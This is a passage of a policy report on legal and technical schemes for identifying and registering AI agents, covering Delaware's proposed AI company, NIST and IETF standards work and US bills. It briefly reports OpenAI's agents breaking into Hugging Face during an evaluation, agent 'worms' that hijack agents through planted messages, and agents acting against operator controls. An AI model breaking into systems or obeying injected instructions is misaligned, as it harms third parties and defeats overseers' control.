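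The bill would replace a companies law from 1972. When the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June, critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026) in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The bill then stalled, and the governing party revived the committee debate in August, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. The government also decided to amend the bill, and the main change affects automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The bill was still under debate in late September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta* (2026).

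### Delaware's artificial intelligence companies

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a trial of the AIC, a legal entity for AI agents. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that giving agents a legal form would create a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. John Nay founded Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the trial.

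*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a Delaware General Assembly draft bill dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have a single owner and be managed by an AI agent. A committee would approve each trial, which could last up to 24 months. The AIC would need minimum capital, and its owner would have to be able to switch the agent off. The Secretary of State could order the company dissolved for breaking the law or acting outside its approved purpose.

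Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose its owner's name and contact details, a registration number, the liability protections that apply and where to complain. The hotel would learn more from this than from the Argentine naming rule. But a trial's owner must be an organisation, such as a Delaware limited liability company, and Arbel and colleagues point out that many states let such companies keep their owners' names private. The hotel could therefore sue the organisation without learning who owns it. The required disclosures also don't include a cryptographic signature, so an impostor could copy them, although the committee could add further requirements.

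Courts often have to establish intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can derive from its training. A claimant would not have to prove what happened inside the model. These presumptions treat the agent as a legal actor, but the draft does not sort agents by their goals, so it offers mostly what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity.

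The trial would exclude the people who most need help finding a defendant. An AIC could test its business only with counterparties, which the draft defines as organisations, so Maria's suitcase customers couldn't take part. Records that companies submit to the regulators would be exempt from public disclosure, though the committee would have to publish a final report.

In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). By 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

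## Which agents and which actions would be covered

A requirement to register agents or give them identifiers could apply to every agent, to agents above some level of autonomy, to agents in certain sectors, or to any agent that takes certain actions. Most of the research proposals base coverage on actions.

| Rule | Proposal | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent | Blycha and colleagues | Any agent, from its creation |
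| Level of autonomy | Hadfield, in the PNAS article | Agents that operate with a high degree of autonomy in markets |
| Sector | Arbel and colleagues, lighter version | Finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving |
| Action | Arbel and colleagues, full version | Economically significant actions |
| Action | Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* | Large payments and contacting people |
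| Action | Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, in AI Frontiers | Opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials |

### Every agent, autonomy or sector

A rule that covers every agent would spare officials from judging which ones are risky, but it would also apply to a program that turns down a home's heating at night. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues doubt that a universal requirement is justified, because IDs impose burdens and nobody yet knows their wider effects. The rule would also need a clear boundary between agents and ordinary software, which agents blur by writing ordinary programs that then deal with other businesses.

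Autonomy seems closer to the real concern, since an agent that works for days without supervision is harder to hold anyone responsible for. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that an agent following a fixed sequence of steps may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need much more, but it notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes several attempts. Some researchers look at how long an agent's tasks would take a human, others at how closely a person supervises it, and the paper itself tries inspecting the agent's code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares further scales, including one based on the user's role. These measures can give different results for the same agent. For example, one that completes a month's programming but asks permission for every change would rate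 as highly autonomous by task length but not by supervision.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, because even a very capable agent can be set to ask before it acts. Autonomy is therefore easy to change. If Maria ticks a box that lets her assistant book without asking, its autonomy rises, but the hotel receives the same request. Without a certificate, the hotel couldn't tell whether the rule applied.

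Sectors are easier to recognise, and many already have regulators. Arbel and colleagues note that banks already face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. But a general-purpose agent doesn't stay in one sector. Maria's assistant might renew a prescription, pay a bill and book a hotel in the same afternoon. A list of sectors can also leave out most agents. The EU's register covers only certain high-risk uses of AI, and Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside it.

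### Why most proposals choose actions

Many risky actions require the cooperation of a business that can check the agent first. A bank can ask for an ID before transferring money, and a laboratory supplier can do the same before shipping biological materials. Neither has to know how autonomous the agent is or who built it. Some of these businesses already check people's identities for the same actions. Agents could take all other actions without an ID.

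The actions on these lists can also do unusual damage. An ID helps a bank refuse a large payment from an agent that is likely to malfunction, and helps investigators if something goes wrong. Contacting people matters because an agent may persuade or hire them to do things that software can't. Chan and colleagues therefore include telephone services, online messaging and crowdwork platforms, where people do small jobs for pay. Extra computing power lets somebody run many more agents. The concern with biology and chemistry is weapons, and *Visibility into AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, prioritizes scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

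Rules about actions need thresholds, and an agent can stay below a threshold by splitting one large payment into many small ones. The US regulator for commodity trading has a similar problem with human traders, so it collects identifying information on those who trade above a certain amount to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. Adding up an agent's small payments across several banks would require a way to recognise the agent at each bank, so small payments might need identifiers too.

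### Four agents under the four rules

The table shows how each rule would apply to four imaginary agents. The sector rule is assumed to cover finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving, and the action rule is assumed to cover large payments, contacting people, renting computing power and ordering biological materials.

| Agent | Every agent | High autonomy | Certain sectors | Certain actions |
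|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home assistant that runs the heating and buys groceries | Yes | Depends on whether it asks before buying | No | Only if it makes a large payment or contacts someone |
| Coding agent used inside a games company | Yes | Probably | No, though the same agent at a bank would count | Only if it rents computing power or contacts someone |
| Agent that trades shares for a fund | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves each trade | Yes | Yes, for large trades |
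| Hobbyist's agent that handles email and travel | Yes, but the rule is hard to enforce | Probably, if anyone assesses it | No | Yes, when it emails people |

An agent can be highly autonomous and still pose little risk. A home assistant, for example, may adjust the heating thousands of times without asking for approval, and the worst result is a cold house.

The trading agent is the easiest case, but a rule based on autonomy could still miss important trading programs. Those involved in the 2010 flash crash were far simpler than today's agents and would probably have scored low on most autonomy scales. A rule about finance or large trades could have covered them if it didn't define "agent" too narrowly.

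The coding agent is a harder case because it may never deal with an outsider. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it downloads and uses only for its own work. Chan and colleagues argue that agents used internally may need particular attention at organisations such as banks and cloud providers, because society depends on them. An internal agent can also affect outsiders unexpectedly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A rule about actions would have missed those agents because a break-in doesn't involve an ID check, while a rule for every agent would have formally applied to them but had no practical effect.

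### Self-hosted agents and agents assembled from parts

A hobbyist's agent may have no deployer to give it an ID. OpenClaw, a free toolkit for building agents, came out in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Reid and colleagues, people used it to create agents that could check in for flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage personal accounts. OpenClaw's code is public, so even if the developers added an ID feature, users could remove it.

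If the model also runs at home, no company can monitor the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and agents who deal with the agent could report incidents instead. They acknowledge that a report about an anonymous agent may give investigators little useful information.

Agents that users assemble from several companies' products are also easy to miss, because each company sees only its own part. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could build an agent this way so that no single company sees the whole of it. A rule about actions works better for such agents than a rule about models or deployers, because a bank can ask for an ID no matter what combination of software sent the payment.

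The size of this gap depends on how good downloadable models are. In 2024 Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. The best models are still available only through deployers, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The average difference in capability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

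Other measurements give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be more reliable, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Even with this lag, downloadable models are good enough to do serious harm. In an October 2026 report featured on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, one of them, GLM 5.3, used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

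A self-hosted agent can therefore do most of what a commercial agent could do a few months earlier. But the largest downloadable models need much more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people who want to use them have to rent hardware or pay a company to run the model. The provider could then ask them questions.

### Pressure from compute providers and services

*Visibility into AI Agents* identifies compute providers, the companies that rent out computers, as one of two groups that could put pressure on people who run their own agents. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of hardware, which is often cheaper to rent than to buy because large data centres have economies of scale. The provider can see that a customer is using an unusual amount of computing power. If it can also establish that the customer is running agents, it could ask for proof that the agents carry identifiers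 or that the customer keeps logs.

Monitoring by compute providers would work best for large deployments, which can do the most damage. It wouldn't cover a hobbyist running one agent or a company using its own data centre. It also carries a serious privacy risk. Chan and colleagues note that a handful of providers dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. A provider with poor security could also leak the information it collected.

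The other group is the services that agents use, which can encourage the use of IDs regardless of where the agent runs. A bank could accept only agents with IDs from deployers it trusts. A hotel could let other agents in but accept only, say, five booking requests an hour from any account without an ID. Maria would never notice this limit, but a malfunctioning agent would need at least seven hours to book forty rooms, and the staff might catch the problem before then. The agent could still get around the limit by opening more accounts or spreading its requests across forty hotels.

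Strict services may also push agents elsewhere. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn in AI Frontiers that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly authorises them. A hobbyist could presumably retrain a downloaded model to accept such transactions without authorisation.

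### Separate channels for agents

It would be easier to require IDs if agents connected to services separately from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this separate route an agent channel. The hotel could keep its website for people and build another interface for software to search for and book rooms. Agents could also have their own block of IP addresses, or separate equipment to route their traffic. This is similar to the guest network on a home Wi-Fi router, which gives visitors internet access but keeps their devices away from the family's computers.

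A separate channel for agents would help most in an emergency. Researchers have demonstrated "worms" for AI agents, which are messages or images that hijack an agent and make it pass them on to other agents. If one were spreading, the hotel could close the agent channel while people continued to book through the website. The channel could also have its own rules for reversing mistaken bookings. An interface that sends only room types and prices gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions than a web page with text and pictures, although it doesn't remove the danger. Separate records would also show how much of the hotel's business comes through agents.

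Agents would need a reason to use the channel. The hotel could make it faster than the website and allow more requests. In 2025 Chan and colleagues thought agents might prefer such channels because they struggled with websites designed for people. The researchers warned that this advantage might not last, and agents that work through a browser are now common.

Some ordinary programs would use the channel too, but Chan and colleagues don't consider this a major problem, since the same rules could apply to them. It would be worse if too few agents used it. If the hotel then closed the channel during an attack, most of the infected agents might still be on its website.

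### Checks on people and dependence on a few companies

An agent without an ID can use a hotel's website as a person would. The hotel could use CAPTCHAs or look for visitors who click faster than people do, and demand an ID from any visitor that appears to be an agent. But CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and an agent can click more slowly. For risky actions, a service could instead ask for proof of human identity, as banks do, though Chan and colleagues point out that an agent might forge documents or steal real ones.

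The burden on people is another reason to limit the requirement to a few important actions. Otherwise, Maria might have to upload her passport just to book a room herself.

Chan and colleagues worry that if services accept only agents from a few approved companies, those companies could influence the regulators meant to supervise them, and a fault at any one company would affect more people. A dominant company might also refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this to restaurant reviews, which a restaurant can't move from Yelp to Google. If an agent's good record were equally hard to move, its owner would have a strong reason to stay with the same company. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large platforms to work with their competitors, but it isn't clear whether similar rules could apply to agent IDs.

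A poor system may also be hard to replace once everybody uses it. Internet providers use a protocol to tell each other where to send traffic, but it doesn't verify the information they share. In 2008 a Pakistani provider that was trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A more secure version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

### Free IDs, voluntary standards and reduced liability

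A free service modelled on Let's Encrypt would keep IDs available to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that the software people use to run agents could automatically request an ID, as websites request their certificates, and attach it to the agent's messages. A hobbyist could then use services that require IDs without switching to a commercial agent.

An ID that anyone can get automatically would let a forum recognise and block the same agent later, at least until its owner requested a new ID, but it wouldn't prove that the owner is honest. A bank that wanted somebody to hold responsible for a large transfer would also need identity binding, which is harder to provide for free. Free IDs therefore seem best suited to ordinary services, with stronger checks for the few actions that justify them.

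Voluntary standards would put less pressure on users than a legal requirement. They can also become nearly universal, as encrypted web connections did without a central authority enforcing them. Browsers warned people about unencrypted sites, and search engines also encouraged the change. Large companies could similarly encourage the use of agent IDs by preferring to deal with agents that carry them. If governments did introduce requirements, Chan and colleagues suggest applying them only to businesses above a certain size, because business uses may matter more than personal ones.

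A government could reward people who comply instead of having services turn away those who don't. Chan and colleagues propose that courts consider identifiers and similar measures when deciding how much the user of a self-hosted agent owes for harm. They cite the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which proposed protecting companies from private lawsuits if they followed good security practices. Werbach would similarly offer legal protections to deployers who register their agents. This could appeal to careful hobbyists, who would otherwise pay for an agent's mistakes from their own savings. But they would need to know about the offer before anything went wrong, so the best place to tell them might be the toolkit they use to build the agent.

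## Work by standards bodies and technical agencies

Chan and colleagues wanted people to try voluntary standards for agent IDs before any law required them. Several standards bodies have since taken up agent identity, but most started with a company's need to control its own agents. They have paid much less attention to how a business such as a hotel can trace somebody else's agent.

### NIST's initiative and its request for information

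The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many companies follow voluntarily. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The programme covers agents in general, including those that shop or manage email for ordinary people.

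In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines and research into how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. The main aim is to encourage adoption. NIST feared that people wouldn't use agents they couldn't trust, and that incompatible systems would divide the market. The stated aims don't include helping people harmed by an agent, though research on identity could serve that purpose too.

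CAISI had already asked the public in January how to secure AI agents that can change things outside themselves. It asked about threats, security practices, ways to test security, limits on where agents run, and further research and policy. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

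*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive replies. Nearly all respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing guidance instead of starting again. Many also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, with limited permissions that could be revoked at machine speed. They considered NIST's digital identity guidelines the right foundation, but incomplete for agents.

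Companies disagreed about how to design an identity system for agents. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposed an Agent Name Service that ties an agent's identity to a web address. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Ericsson compared agents to insiders whom an organisation shouldn't trust automatically. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that every other firm will have to build on whichever design NIST chooses, giving the firm that proposed it a lasting advantage.

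Trade associations asked for the guidance to stay voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that this would make much difference, because courts may treat a NIST standard as the test of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require compliance. If so, which agents a standard covers matters even when the standard is voluntary.

Anthropic and Microsoft raised a problem related to accountability, arguing that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, a travel company's assistant could delete customer records using permissions it was given, without anyone having broken in.

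NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) partly fills this gap. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. This excludes actions that an operator or attacker ordered, such as those of a fraudster's agent or an agent hijacked by hidden instructions. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

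Under these practices, the organisation running the agent contacts the victims. The research proposals also cover cases where the victim notices the harm first and has to find the organisation. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### The concept paper on agent identity

NIST's most detailed work on identity comes from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and writes guides to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project of this kind and ask for comments. The project would show an organisation how to tell its agents from its human staff, limit what the agents can do, link each agent to the users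 who authorised it, and log its actions.

Standards bodies and technical agencies ask many questions that also come up in the research. They ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to cancel its keys, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter and that lead back to a human's approval.

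The scope is much narrower than the questions suggest. Booth and colleagues would start with agents inside businesses and government agencies, where the organisation has more control. They suggest using these agents to help staff with everyday work, analyse security data, and develop software. The first phase excludes "external agents from untrusted sources", though later phases could cover public-facing or personal agents. The travel company could therefore use the guide for an agent that manages its employees' calendars, but the guide would not help the hotel deal with a stranger's reservation agent.

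The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Pindrop, a voice-security company, welcomed the focus on businesses' own agents and argued that everything an agent does depends on whether a real person gave the original approval. If a fraudster had approved the Lisbon trip while posing as Maria, every later signature could still be valid.

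Astral (2026), in *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, accepts that businesses need the work but objects to its scope. It asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one central issuer. These would suit agents that meet on open networks and have no common employer.

So far the NCCoE has produced advice but not yet the example system. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post based partly on the comments, warns against giving agents their users' passwords or keys that never expire. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and that short-lived agents have short-lived credentials.

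According to the post, the NCCoE started with businesses' own agents because a company can issue and cancel their credentials with existing technology. A company has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and if the agent uses the customer's login, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to the agent's user, but NIST describes this work as early. Customers will keep sharing their passwords unless the safer method is also easy to use.

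In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting login tokens from theft and misuse. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. On 10 November, Galluzzo was still describing the demonstration project as a planned one. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

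### The OpenID Foundation and the IETF

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper recommends that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonating their users, which would help both the company running the agent, such as a travel company, and the business the agent deals with, such as a hotel.

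The white paper isn't a standard, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes it as a call to action in its reply to NIST's request. The foundation also warns that people expect more detailed control over agents than existing identity systems provide. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that one part of the white paper would work on a large scale, because it relies on sending approval requests to the user, and agents can make requests faster than people can answer them.

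Much of the technology these bodies want to reuse comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF, and the draft expires after six months unless somebody renews it. A working group can adopt a draft and take over its development, but the draft must pass further review before it becomes a standard. An individual draft is therefore weak evidence of agreement within the industry.

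Some finished IETF standards suit agents even though they were written for ordinary apps. One lets an app request permission for something specific, such as paying 300 euros to a particular hotel, instead of general access to a bank account. Another ties a token to a private key, as Drake's scheme does.

The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group develops ways for running programs to identify themselves to each other. Its work builds on SPIFFE, an existing framework that gives each program a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards and guidance documents and rated only the combination of WIMSE and SPIFFE ready for production. The combination handles identity but not permissions.

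The OAuth working group has adopted two drafts that NIST considers promising for agents:

- **Transaction Tokens** record who made a request and what it was for. A company's programs pass the record along as they handle the request, which should stop permissions from growing on the way. The draft is for programs within one trusted domain. The travel company could use it between Maria's assistant and the sub-agent comparing prices, but not to pass her authority to the separate booking company.
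- **Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant** does cross company boundaries. An employer's login provider can vouch for an employee to another firm's software, so an agent can use that software on the employee's behalf. But both firms have to trust the same provider, and Maria has no such provider when she books a holiday for herself.

Web Bot Auth, which has its own working group, is more useful to the hotel because it lets websites recognise other companies' agents.

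The individual drafts contain more of what the researchers wanted. McGuinness's proposal for a compulsory instance identifier and Drake's proposal for a register of agents each have a single author. Otsuka and colleagues also examined AIMS, an individual draft submitted to the WIMSE group. It combines existing standards into a plan for managing an agent's identity throughout its life, but important parts of its security section were still unwritten in April 2026.

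### Traceable identity in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international report on AI safety research. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include people from AI companies, government institutes and universities. One of them is Alan Chan, lead author of the main papers on visibility and agent IDs. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the second of which is traceable identity.

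The principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers together with credentials that grant specific permissions, expire, and can't be transferred by the agent. These have three functions:

1. A counterparty can check whom it is dealing with.
2. Investigators can later attribute an action to the right agent or deployment.
3. Somebody can intervene if the agent malfunctions or causes harm.

This is close to what Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, but the phrase "agent or deployment" does not specify how precise the identifier has to be.

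The companion report divides the work among four groups. The model's developer should provide verifiable information about its origin and abilities, and announce important changes such as further training. The agent's builder should create the system that issues credentials and give the agent proof of who authorised it. The deployer should decide which identity rules suit the agent's work, manage its credentials, and have them checked again when the agent or its model changes. Cloud providers should tie credentials to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

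If the travel company switched to a new model, for example, the new model's developer would supply the facts about it, and the travel company would have to renew its assistant's credentials. Organisations also need a rule for agents that keep running after their users log off. Those agents' credentials might expire, pass to somebody else, or require new approval.

Short-lived agents make this harder. A company may create and delete them too quickly to give each a permanent credential, so the companion report points to temporary ones. These limit what a thief can do, but they don't help an investigator months later unless someone has recorded which agent held which credential. The report's next principle, auditability, calls for such records and leaves whoever coordinates a group of agents to keep them consistent across organisations, though none of this is binding on companies.

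### How much of the research agenda survives

Standards bodies have most fully taken up the parts of the research agenda about authentication and permission. They broadly agree that agents should have their own credentials, that these should expire, and that an agent shouldn't pass on more authority than it has. The parts meant to help outsiders investigate an incident are much less developed.

| Proposal | Closest official or standards work | What is missing |
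|---|---|---|
| An identifier for every instance | WIMSE and SPIFFE identify running programs; China is developing identifiers for instances | Agreement on what counts as an instance |
| Links between an agent and its sub-agents | Transaction Tokens carry a request's origin through one company's systems | A shared record of descent across companies, including copies and branches |
| Tracing by outsiders after an incident | Web Bot Auth identifies the company behind a signed request | A common way to report an agent and get an answer |
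| A public register | China has called for a central registration platform | An equivalent in NIST's work or the adopted IETF drafts |

China's national standards committee for information technology is working on more aspects of agent identification and registration than NIST is. Its Agent Interconnection projects cover identifiers for software packages and individual instances, as well as registration, authentication and the issuing of credentials. How much a business such as a hotel could learn from the register depends on who is allowed to search it.

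The word "registry" can be misleading, because the identity registries that NIST describes in its August post are products that companies use to keep track of their own agents. The travel company might learn from such a list that `travel-1:b1` belongs to Maria's assistant, but the list doesn't help a hotel that can't search it.

Sub-agents raise a similar problem. A token can show that the assistant gave the reservation agent permission to spend 300 euros, but not that the assistant split from an earlier conversation or that another branch read the same malicious web page. Chan and colleagues wanted links to ancestors and descendants partly for this reason. The adopted OAuth drafts track a request and its permissions, which is enough to decide whether to allow a booking but may not be enough to find every agent that shares a fault.

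Overall, this work serves access control inside organisations more than accountability to third parties. The strongest evidence is the NCCoE's decision to begin with businesses' own agents and leave out untrusted external ones. Its logging goal concerns activity within a particular system, platform or network, and its desired outcomes are mostly about helping organisations adopt agents safely. The two OAuth drafts have the same emphasis, since one works within a single domain and the other assumes a shared login provider. Web Bot Auth, the OpenID Foundation's white paper and the Singapore Consensus give third parties a larger role, but of the three, only Web Bot Auth is being developed as a technical standard.

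The travel company's internal controls can still protect a hotel that never sees an identifier, for example by limiting how many rooms each agent may book. But the company may have little reason to set such limits, or to investigate a complaint, if the hotel bears the loss.

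## How legislators and governments have responded

Three bills in the US Congress deal with identifying AI agents, and New York's legislature has passed another. They have different aims, and none would require every agent to be registered.

| Bill | Agents covered | What must be identified or registered | Who enforces it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Agents that people use on platforms with over 50 million US customers | The agent's provider, in a federal register | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026; in committee |
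| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on an organisation's own systems | Each agent, in the organisation's inventory, and who built and runs it | Nobody, for most organisations | Introduced in the House in September 2026 |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Bots, including agents, that visit any website | The bot's identity and purpose | FTC and the states | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; in committee |
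| New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Bots, including agents, that visit news sites | The software, the company behind it and its purpose | New York's attorney general | Passed on 5 June 2026; still unsigned on 13 October |

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

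### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments. The congressional record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no cosponsor listed, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Accounts differ on whether Warner has introduced it, mainly because several were published before he did, including DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), which correctly called it a draft on 1 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill as having the same main parts as the draft.

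Sen. Mark Warner's draft bill aims mainly to promote competition. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), from his office, warns that dominant platforms could restrict rival agents or steer users toward their own products. The bill would let Amazon customers use an agent of their choice to shop there.

The bill covers "custodial user agents", which the June draft defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to act for them on a large platform. The authorisation must have documented limits, and the user must be able to cancel it. Large platforms include shops, social networks, and financial and AI services that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

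The hotel in Lisbon is far too small to count. But suppose Maria's assistant uses a travel site that is large enough. Under the draft, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The travel company registers with the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, before its assistant connects to the site. The FTC may accept the company's own declaration that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
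2. Maria authorises the assistant. The site has to let it do what she could do herself, such as book a room or change her account settings, through an interface open to outside agents.
3. The site verifies that the assistant's request is really on Maria's behalf, using procedures that the FTC sets.
4. If Maria cancels the permission, the site hears promptly and may shut the assistant out.

Although Warner's office describes a registry of agents, the draft requires only their providers to register. The travel site could find out that a registered company runs the assistant, but the registry wouldn't distinguish `travel-1:a3` from the company's thousands of other instances. The news site CyberScoop reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft doesn't expressly require this, though it does require requests to be verifiable.

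Removing a provider from the register would affect all of its agents. It isn't clear how much misconduct would justify removal, because one clause lets the FTC remove a provider if any of its agents has broken a duty, while another attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a pattern.

People who run agents only for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist with a self-hosted agent would have to register to get the guaranteed access, and the agent would have to meet the same standards as a commercial one. Most of those standards are duties to the user, who in this case is the hobbyist.

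### Duties of loyalty

In its summary of the draft, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) says that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a lawyer or trustee must put a client's interests first. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and use it only to provide the service, never for advertising or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
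- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request; and
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and only if that agent owes the same duties.

The user can't waive any of these duties, even by contract. Under the last one, Maria's assistant would need her specific permission before giving the hotel booking to `booker-5:k7`.

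The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certified agent's provider would be presumed to comply, though an opponent could rebut this with evidence. No certifier could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But a certifier could earn all its income from the companies it certifies, so the rule wouldn't prevent another TRUSTe.

NIST would have to identify open protocols for agents within 180 days of the bill becoming law, or write model standards if none existed. The protocols or standards would cover credentials for delegating limited, revocable authority, ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, immediate notice of cancelled permissions, and records that an auditor can check. NIST's current work on identity begins with agents inside businesses, so the bill would require it to address consumers' agents much sooner.

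Platforms could also protect themselves by charging reasonable fees for heavy use, setting security standards, and refusing agents that are unregistered or repeatedly help with fraud. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report this to the FTC and give the provider its reasons and time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days). The provider could appeal to the FTC. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

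### What registration would and wouldn't achieve

Hadfield's proposal would make registration a condition of doing any business. Warner's would require it only for guaranteed access to large platforms, so an unregistered agent could still send abusive emails or book directly with a hotel. For many companies, that access may be worth more than the limited liability Werbach offers. For instance, if Perplexity registered its Comet browser's agent, Amazon would need a good reason to keep it out. Someone using an agent for fraud has much less to gain from registering.

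Agents may also reach a platform without registering. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. The bill assumes that agents will enter through a "separate door", much like the agent channels that Chan and colleagues proposed. A provider can avoid the register and the duties if its agents work well enough through the ordinary website.

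The draft does little for outsiders whom an agent harms. The agent's records go to the user, who can also have them deleted. The draft's procedure for filing complaints with the FTC covers users, large platforms and agents, but doesn't mention anyone else. A hotel left with forty cancelled rooms would have neither the records nor a clear right to complain. The draft would, however, require federal agencies to form a working group on harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes.

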